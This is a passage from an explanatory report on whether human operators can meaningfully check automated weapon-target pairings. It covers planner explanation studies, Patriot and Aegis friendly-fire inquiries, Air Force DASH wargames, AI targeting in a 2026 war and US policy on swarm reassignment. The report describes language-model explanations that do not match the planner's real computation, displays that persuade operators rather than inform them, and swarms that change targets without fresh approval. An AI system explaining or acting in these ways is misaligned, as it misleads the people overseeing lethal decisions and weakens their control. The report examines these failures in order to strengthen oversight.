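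A full list of differences could be very long, so the software has to choose. It always reports which robots would change tasks, with their capabilities and the requirements of the tasks. It reports a difference in time only if this exceeds 10%, whether for the whole mission, one task or one robot. Schneider and colleagues set this threshold by simulating many questions with different thresholds and looking for the point where the effect of raising it dropped off. Fixed sentence templates then turn the selected differences into text. (In a mission of an hour, the 10% rule would hide a delay of five minutes, which might matter a great deal to someone under rubble.)

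In one example, a dump truck replaces an ambulance for clearing debris. The mission then takes 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55, and the explanation gives the vehicles' speeds as a possible reason, listing 40 metres per second for the ambulance and 4 for the truck. An operator who knew that the ambulance's true speed was 8 could spot the error at once. The method of Zehtabi and colleagues, applied to a similar speed error, reported that the alternative took 16.71 minutes longer and listed the minutes for each task, but not the speeds.

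Schneider and colleagues compared the two methods with 22 participants, 11 for each. Every participant reviewed six plans for four emergency vehicles and seven tasks. Two plans used correct inputs, and each of the other four had five errors planted in its inputs. Participants first judged whether the plan was correct. If they suspected an error, they could ask questions, correct the inputs and then state whether any errors remained.

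| | CE-MRS | Zehtabi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements before any explanation | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Planted errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary corrections, average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Correct judgements at the end | 18.2% | 22.7% |

People with CE-MRS fixed about three of the five errors in a plan, twice as many as the other group, and made fewer unnecessary changes. They did better on errors about equipment and task requirements, but the two groups did not differ significantly on errors about speeds.

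They were no better at judging whether the result was correct. At least one error remained in 75% of the scenarios with CE-MRS and in all of them with the other method, so someone who always answered that errors remained would have scored far higher than either group. Finding three errors may have convinced people that they had found them all. The first judgements were not impressive either, since calling every plan wrong would have been correct for four of the six plans (67%).

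The comparison mostly shows the value of displaying the inputs. Both methods answered the same kind of question, but for some planted errors the older method could only display a message that the alternative would not run. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much either method helped.

### Showing the reasoning before anyone asks

An operator can ask a useful "why" question only if something in the plan already looks wrong to her. A transparency display shows some of the planner's reasoning with every recommendation, without waiting for her to ask. Many designs follow a model with three levels of information: the proposed action, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain the prediction is.

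Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the three levels on people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. The recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. People performed better when the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and predictions, and their workload and response time did not increase. Always accepting the recommendation would have been right only 62.5% of the time, so people could not have performed very well just by agreeing more often.

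DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, counts this experiment among five early ones on transparency and reports that information about an agent's reasoning generally brought improvements. According to a later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, transparency should improve performance without adding workload if the display is well designed.

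Experiments at the University of Western Australia give a less encouraging picture of what the improvement consists of. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two of them, with 73 and 88 students. In each trial, software recommended one of two vehicles for a mission based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. One recommendation in five was wrong because the software had missed a factor such as rain or miscalculated its effect. A detailed display showed the scores as bars, with a symbol for every factor the software had included, so a missing symbol could reveal an omission.

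In the first experiment, the detailed display raised the share of correct recommendations that people accepted from 88% to 92%, or about three more correct ones accepted for every 100 recommendations overall. On average, people rejected fewer wrong recommendations with the detailed display than with the simple one, but the difference was not significant.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six experiments with this task. Detailed displays made people more accurate, faster and more trusting of the software, and lowered their workload. But accuracy improved because people accepted more good advice. They did not reject significantly more bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with advice in general.

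An overall accuracy score can hide this pattern. If an operator rejects 70% of wrong recommendations with either display, the rise from 88% to 92% lifts her total accuracy from 84.4% to 87.6%. She rejects fewer good plans, which is useful, but accepts just as many bad ones.

Offering the details on request did not help. When participants could choose, they opened the detailed display in only about 40% of missions, and 33 of the 161 never opened it. They chose it more often for missions that looked difficult, but not significantly more often for those labelled high risk. Operators would therefore be unlikely to look more closely at a pairing that seems simple but is wrong.

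Another option is to show the operator the reasoning without a recommendation, so that she has to form her own view. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students and a similar task. Without a recommendation, people were slightly better at noticing whether the displayed information was accurate (94% against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%) and took longer.

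Showing operators the software's confidence may add little. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people used advice more accurately when given information about the reasoning behind it, but not when given information about confidence. In a swarm, a confidence figure would also come from the same model as the plan, so it would not account for anything missing from that model. For example, a planner with no data on a farmhouse can report 95% confidence that a heavy charge will destroy the truck next to it, without considering the risk to the farmhouse.

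### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a planner's output into ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions, but its explanations are not guaranteed to match the planner's computation. Asked why drone A does not take target 1, it might answer that A is better suited to target 2, even though A scores higher at target 1. The answer sounds reasonable, and an operator who has only the finished plan cannot easily tell that it is false.

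If a conventional solver made the plan, a fairly simple solution is to have the software solve the operator's alternative and use the language model only to put the result into words. A separate program can check that every drone and number in the text matches the solver's output. The templates in CE-MRS avoid the problem altogether, but they produce stiff sentences and cover only a fixed set of questions.

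An explanation is harder to check if the language model chose the pairings itself, because the model writes the explanation separately and may leave out whatever determined the pairings. One test is to change the condition given as the reason and plan again. If the model wrote that drone A lacks the battery for target 1, the software can give A a full battery in a copy of the problem. If A still doesn't get target 1, the battery was not the whole reason, and may not have been a reason at all.

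Research on these planners has so far focused on whether the missions succeed. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), language models write code to divide reconnaissance among drones, and the swarm located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. It is unknown whether an operator could have predicted any of the 11 failures from the plan. *UAV-SwarmAgent* lists a study of how well users detect errors among its next steps.

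### Persuading without informing

These results support the objection that explanations can persuade operators without informing them. Suppose trees block the view of target 2, so A is really worth 6 points there, but the planner still uses 9. The proposed plan is then really worth 17 points, and the operator's alternative, with A on target 1, is worth 18. When she asks why A does not take target 1, the software reports that her alternative would lose two points. The comparison is correct given the planner's table, but it leads her to reject the better plan.

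Some people who are given explanations do reject bad advice. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the software recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time, and people who had both the recommendation and the additional information chose correctly 91% of the time. Even if they accepted every right recommendation, they must have rejected nearly half of the wrong ones to reach that score. However, this does not show how much of their scepticism came from the explanation.

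In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) varied the reliability and transparency of a swarm while 32 people carried out tasks with it. Trust based on the swarm's reliability was correlated with fewer correct rejections, while trust based on its transparency was correlated with more. These correlations do not prove that transparency caused the better judgements.

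In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, 32 people supervised drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the good ones but rejected fewer of the bad ones. Hussein and colleagues conclude that people need transparency to stay involved in decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable.

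Explanations seem to help mainly when they contain something operators can check against their own knowledge. An ambulance speed of 40 metres per second is easy to recognise as wrong, but a loss of two points is not. Even a visible clue may be of little use under time pressure. The Australian students could have spotted each missing symbol, but they had at most 30 seconds per decision. The participants in the CE-MRS study were asked to look for errors and spent at least an hour on training and six plans. A swarm operator with three seconds for each pairing is in a position closer to that of the students.

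A short explanation can also expose what the planner left out. In the farmhouse example, if an operator asks why the heavy charge goes to the fuel truck, the software could display only the scores, 12.1 points for this plan and 11 for the alternative. Those scores are correct and give her no reason to object. If the software also listed the inputs to the score, which are the value of each truck and each charge's chance of destroying it, she could see that the planner had not considered the house.

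## How do crews approve automated weapon-target pairings in air defence and air battle management?

Air defence crews were approving computer-generated weapon-target pairings long before anyone flew a drone swarm. The US Army fielded Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system, in January 1984. Its computers can identify a target, match an interceptor to it and fire while a small crew watches. Patriot has shot down friendly aircraft, and the inquiries that followed describe what the crews knew when they accepted a wrong proposal.

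### From track to launch

An engagement goes through six steps:

1. Tracking: the radar detects an object and follows it.
2. Classification: the computer works out what the object is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It uses the flight path and other signs, including whether the object answers a coded "identify friend or foe" (IFF) signal.
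3. Threat ranking: the computer predicts where a missile will land, so that the defenders can ignore one that is heading for empty desert.
4. Pairing: the computer matches a launcher and an interceptor to the target.
5. Approval: the crew authorises the engagement or, in some modes, merely refrains from stopping it.
6. Launch: the interceptor flies towards the target, and the operator can still abort it.

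The crew of a Patriot battery sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A ballistic missile icon does not by itself show how well the track fitted the criteria. To question the classification, the crew needs other information, such as a radio report or the flight plans of friendly aircraft.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are much more likely to be misidentified. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic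 mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement.

The US Navy's Aegis system runs on cruisers and destroyers. Its crew sits in the ship's combat information centre and combines the ship's radar tracks with IFF replies and with positions that other ships and aircraft send over the Link 16 data link. The captain can make the final decision to fire, as in the 2024 case described below.

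The US Army's newer Integrated Battle Command System connects radars and launchers that used to work in separate units. A crew can see tracks from distant radars, which gives it more evidence about what a track is. The software can also pair a target with another unit's launcher. Such a pairing is harder to judge because the crew may know little about the state of a launcher it does not operate.

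### Why the pairing gets little separate attention

A ballistic missile flying at 1.5 kilometres per second covers 90 kilometres in a minute. Hawley considers such engagements too complex and too fast for people to control directly. An operator who needs three seconds to consider a pairing could consider three in ten seconds, but would have no time left to check the classification each pairing depends on.

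The serious decision within one battery is whether to fire at all, since it usually matters little which launcher fires. That decision depends on the track's classification, which determines the target's value in the weapon-target assignment formula. Once the computer has labelled a track as a missile heading for a defended town, the target has a high value and the pairing follows almost automatically. The crew then has little left to decide unless they doubt the label, which would give them good reason to reject the pairing.

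The plan can therefore be feasible and optimal, given the label, and still kill the wrong people. This happened twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal to the object and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

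Patriot's software already used the lack of an IFF response as one of its signs of a hostile missile, so a crew that treated the missing reply as separate confirmation would have counted that evidence twice. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show the aircrew.

The rest of the label came from the flight path. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the threat from Iraq. People had chosen these criteria long before the crew saw the icon, and the crew had no way to revise them in a minute.

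Three other checks might have saved the aircraft:

| Possible check | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| A second, unencrypted IFF code used by all coalition aircraft | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
| The wider picture of air traffic | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Waiting for the flight path to change | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

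If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado. But if the icon had been right, the crew could have been killed while waiting. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a separate US Central Command investigation found no negligence by the crew.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time available for the decision as less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry gives one minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Even one minute left little time to obtain missing codes or reach battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

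### The Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, commanders wanted crews to recheck targets before firing. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

In Hawley's account, the system then reported a false ballistic missile track, which was later traced to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

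Nobody had approved the pairing. The software chose the target, and the launcher was the first one ready. The only human decision just before the launch was about the launchers' status, and the person who made it either did not know or had forgotten what the software would do next. Someone reading a log that showed a human order followed by a launch could easily mistake it for a record of human approval.

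The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and called it hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The safeguard was also badly designed for a hurried conversation, because a phrase that the person giving the order used to mean "prepare" was the machine's command to fire.

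### Rare errors and frequent friendly fire

The Patriot's rate of friendly fire differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, so the two mistakes made up 18% of them.

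Real targets were so rare that even a very accurate classifier's alarms would often have been false. If the software mislabelled one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms over the war and nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false. At one error in 10,000 sorties, about 31% would still be false. An operator who knows only that the software is right 99.9% of the time could trust its alarms far too much.

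The two shootdowns are also not enough to judge how well crews caught errors in general. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries, told CBS News that their screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. Crews evidently did not fire at most of these false targets. But as with the pickup trucks in the Swarm Forge competition, nobody can calculate a detection rate without a count of all the false targets.

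Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

### What the Army changed

Immediately after the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission for every engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the Army never found out what harm the rule would have done.

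Longer-term remedies focused on people. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) blamed 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, during which officers had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. In the 2007 study, Hawley adds that the Army put inexperienced people in key positions and trained crews in routine drills. He traces the accidents to designers who automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without testing whether operators could do it.

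The Army began to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. It also tried a fire coordination centre, a larger command post similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship, because two people in a van no longer seemed enough to make the decision. The Defense Science Board had called for more operator control and for displays and software to support it.

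Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in a 2006 operational test of the new software and command post. However, the crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard. The results are therefore good evidence that the new equipment did not make up for weak training, but they reveal little about what a well-trained crew could do with it.

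By 2017 the Army still had not lengthened the training much, and it moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In later software tests, crews made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He also warned that, in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who trust the system too little could hold it back until they are overwhelmed.

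### The USS *Gettysburg*

One remedy for Patriot's isolation was to give crews a wider picture from other sensors. Aegis ships are supposed to have that picture, but on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship was helping to protect an aircraft carrier from drones and cruise missiles launched by the Houthis in Yemen, and its crew mistook jets returning to the carrier for cruise missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before an interceptor hit it, and a second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

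Several sources of evidence failed at once. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had problems. The IFF system also had frequent faults, and the people on watch did not know that it was not working. A crew can disregard a missing IFF reply if it knows the system is broken, but otherwise it will probably take the missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

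The investigation concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information available to the captain, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet the strike group's staff gave no order in the minutes that followed. Lack of time only partly explains why people who had begun to suspect a mistake did not give one.

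The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The IFF fault also affected other ships. A wider network helps a crew only if the crew can tell which parts of it are working. This is also a concern for the Army's networked command system, where one wrong label could reach several units.

Aegis displays have misled crews before. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to the American Homefront Project (2025), the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

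### DASH 2 and the problem of many options

Air battle managers direct aircraft and choose weapons over a much larger area than a single battery covers, and they usually have minutes to decide. In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of tests, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see whether software could help them. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes the project's leader as saying that decisions were faster and better in the first test.

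The second test, DASH 2, took place in Las Vegas in July 2025 and focused on weapon-target pairing. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software that ranks the available weapon systems for a given target. They watched battle managers work unaided, then built the software and improved it using the managers' comments. The final trials compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

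A pairing can involve more than one weapon and one target. Captain Steven Mohan said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a manager might need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them. The wargame's software also had to account for systems from other services, such as Army missile defence batteries and Navy destroyers.

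The published figures on speed differ. Major General Robert Claude gave one set in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The others come from DefenseScoop's interviews and the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

| Source | Software | Crews without software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in The War Zone | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes |
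| Colonel John Ohlund, in DefenseScoop | 16 times as fast, 30 times as many solutions | – |
| A battle manager, in DefenseScoop | Much faster | About 10 minutes |
| Department of War | Under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options | – |

Software that takes eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times as fast, not 16 times, and ten options are about three times as many as three, not 30 times. The figures may come from different teams or measures. They all support the claim that the software was much quicker, but they are too inconsistent for calculating how much time it would save a real crew.

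Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 for each problem. Reviewing 300 solutions at three seconds each would take a person 15 minutes, almost as long as the crews took to devise three options of their own. In practice, she would read only the top few, so the ranking would largely determine which solution she chose.

Some of the software's options were wrong. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed in cloudy weather, when clouds can block the sensor's view of its target. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and Ohlund said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. He said the software's error rate was about the same as that of humans.

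A single software error can invalidate all ten options. For example, software that ignores cloud may propose ten infrared weapons on an overcast day. If each option instead had an independent 30% chance of being invalid, all ten would fail only about six times in a million. That one correction would have repaired so many recommendations suggests that errors of this kind were common in at least one company's tool.

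A battle manager with a weather report can easily spot the infrared mistake, but other mistakes are harder to spot. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in the test, told DefenseScoop that the software had suggested space and naval systems that would not otherwise have come to mind, but that he lacked the training to use them fully. He was therefore poorly prepared to check the suggestions that made the software most useful to him.

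### DASH 3 and the comparison with people

The third test, in September 2025, moved from choosing weapons to whole courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the main results:

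| | Best software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | Under one minute | About 19 minutes |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the Air Force both ran the experiment and judged the plans. Its officers are qualified to recognise a bad plan, but a fair comparison would also require judges who did not know which plans came from people, and neither account mentions such a precaution.

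The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, whereas the 48% figure is for human performance in general. Picking the best tool after the test can make it look better than it is. If six equally good programs each produce valid plans 80% of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each, the highest score will average about 91% purely by chance. An effect of this size would not explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the average tool might have been much closer to the human crews. A commander choosing a tool before the test also would not know which one would score highest.

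The people worked at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems from other services and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot parts of it. The company that made the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

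These conditions may be fair, because a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and pressure, but they limit what the result means. It shows that well-prepared software can beat hurried people at planning with unfamiliar weapons. It leaves open how the software would compare with an experienced joint staff or cope with uncleaned data.

The cloud problem from DASH 2 also remained largely untested. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. Ohlund reported no hallucinations, meaning made-up or irrelevant output, but a plan without them can still fail if the software did not account for the weather.

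How well crews reviewed the software's plans matters more for oversight, but the published results do not include how many invalid plans they caught or how many valid ones they rejected. If 97 of 100 plans are valid, a crew that catches all three invalid ones but also rejects a tenth of the valid ones loses almost ten valid plans.

One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Such plans are useful as drafts, but it would be alarming if someone approved them unchanged. Since the software saves around 18 minutes, the crew could spend ten of them on review and still finish in little more than half the time needed without the software. However, commanders might demand more plans instead of leaving that time for review.

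A further test in 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory provided a common interface for competing companies' tools. Its software also measured each run in real time, giving operators and developers immediate feedback. Changing the rules is a valuable addition because a plan that was lawful when the software generated it may be forbidden by the time the crew reads it. Henley gives no figures for valid plans, so the 2026 test neither confirms nor corrects the DASH 3 result.

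None of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, Ohlund told Breaking Defense, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The Air Force wants to move successful tools from these unclassified tests to its classified networks.

### Targeting in the Iran war

US forces were already using other AI tools to choose and process targets in combat, mainly the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that, in an earlier demonstration, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A cut of that size also removes many people who might have noticed a mistake.

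In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, the United States fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Just Security cites these figures from a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to the work in Maven.

The rate averages one target every 2.9 minutes, day and night, but each review could have taken longer. If 20 teams had shared the work, each could have spent 58 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many targets before the war. Judging whether the reviews were adequate would require knowing how many people reviewed the targets, for how long and with what information.

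Having enough time to review a pairing does not help if the information is wrong. A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), US officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software. If the target file was out of date, a reviewer who compared the proposed weapon with that file could have found the pairing sensible. She would have needed a recent image or another independent source to discover the school.

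### The September 2026 hearing and the replies

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not amount to human control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes one of them, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

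Mysyshyn argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She doubted whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise an error and intervene before it did harm. The Patriot cases support this argument. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire themselves, but they lacked the evidence they needed to decide otherwise.

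Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations in June, applies the concern to decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. Choosing what force to use involves pairing a weapon with a target. A reviewer can confirm that a building is a military target without having decided whether a large bomb is acceptable there.

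Military leaders had already answered the general criticism. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. His statement about final decisions rules out a machine that fires without a human decision, but it does not answer Mysyshyn's objection, which concerns decisions that a human does make.

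In Task & Purpose, the retired general David Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. Another retired general, Joseph Votel, favours using AI to help select targets because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. Both points are reasonable, and AI may find schools as well as targets that people would have missed. But support and control are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 presumably thought that the decision to fire was still to come.

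The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that rules on human control need to specify time, because people rely more on a machine's recommendation when they are rushed. Hawley similarly criticises the older requirement for "positive human control" over air defence systems, because nobody clearly defined it and officials could consider it met if a person was sitting at the controls.

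A minimum approval time would prevent half-second approvals, but it would not supply missing information. A bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would do more to address that gap. It would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons and, for the first five years, make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

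The bill reported by Axios exempts missile defence systems, presumably including those defending US territory as well as batteries abroad. There is a good argument for this, since a crew with ten seconds may have no time to consult a second source, and failing to fire could cost many lives. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also treats the spread of modern AI to new uses as more urgent than older weapons with narrower tasks. But both Patriot mistakes in 2003 happened in missile defence, and in both the computer had labelled something as a missile when no missile was there. For such systems, the independent check has to be ready before the alarm, with the codes loaded and the data links working, and the crew has to know if the codes are missing or the links are down.

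## Does approval of a target still hold when the swarm reassigns it after losses?

Suppose the operator in the three-drone example has approved the 20-point plan, in which A attacks target 2, B attacks target 1 and C attacks target 3. On the way there, the enemy shoots down A. The two remaining drones can divide the targets in six ways:

| Target for B | Target for C | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15 |
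| 2 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |

The planner picks the 15-point plan. B continues to target 1, C switches from target 3 to target 2, and no drone attacks target 3. If B and C had kept their old targets, they would have scored 11 points.

The operator approved an attack on target 2 and the use of drone C, but not an attack by drone C on target 2. Some swarms make this kind of change without requesting the operator's approval. Auterion's software automatically gives a lost drone's target to another drone, and the vehicles in OPS-USERS could swap tasks among themselves.

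### What the operator approved

Whether her approval covers the new attack depends on what it was an approval of:

| If she approved | Does it cover C attacking target 2? |
|---|---|
| The targets | Yes, because target 2 was on the task list |
| The pairings | No, because this pairing is new |
| The number and type of weapons | Only if C carries the same kind of charge as A |
| The time of the attack | Only if C arrives within the period she had in mind |
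| The expected harm to civilians | Only if C would do no more harm than A |

An "approve" button does not record whether the operator meant to approve only the targets or also the details of each strike, but she can't have approved more than the screen showed her. If it showed a map with three marked targets, she can hardly have approved the size of each charge. If it also listed the drone, charge and arrival time for each target, she had a chance to weigh them, and changing any of them alters what she agreed to.

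Dropping target 3 does not endanger anyone living near it, so the planner would not need her permission for that reason. But suppose the target is a machine gun covering a road that her own troops are about to use. The planner dropped it because the objective function assigns only two points to an attack on it by C. She needs to know quickly that it was dropped, even if she cannot change the decision.

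### Directive 3000.09

US policy mostly ties the operator's choice to the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon's software may rank the selected targets and time the shots. The definition does not address which drone attacks which target. C's move is acceptable under this definition because the operator selected target 2 herself and the planner only ranked it above target 3.

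Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. An operator who marks five tanks in a field has therefore selected them, and the swarm can reassign those five among its remaining drones after a loss. If she instead tells the swarm to attack any tank of a particular model in the valley, she has not selected a target as the directive defines it, and the swarm is an autonomous weapon system.

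That does not make it illegal. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

In the 2012 version, the US Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, must not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. A weapon intended to choose new targets when its link fails still normally needs the senior review, because it has an autonomous mode, but officials can now approve a design that the old rule forbade. Neither version would stop C from attacking target 2 after losing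 contact, since the operator chose that target beforehand.

Two other provisions of the directive go beyond the task list. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive also counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement, so a strike on the right truck can still be unintended if the charge destroys the house next door. Intentions are a difficult standard to apply because an operator who approved three crosses on a map may have had no intentions about C's charge.

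The 2023 version of the directive is the latest listed in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. Its terms remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them and complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Precautions in attack

The most detailed legal duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and protects civilians in wars between states. Britain is a party to it. The United States and Türkiye are not, although many of its rules also bind states as customary law. Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must:

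1. do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one
2. take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
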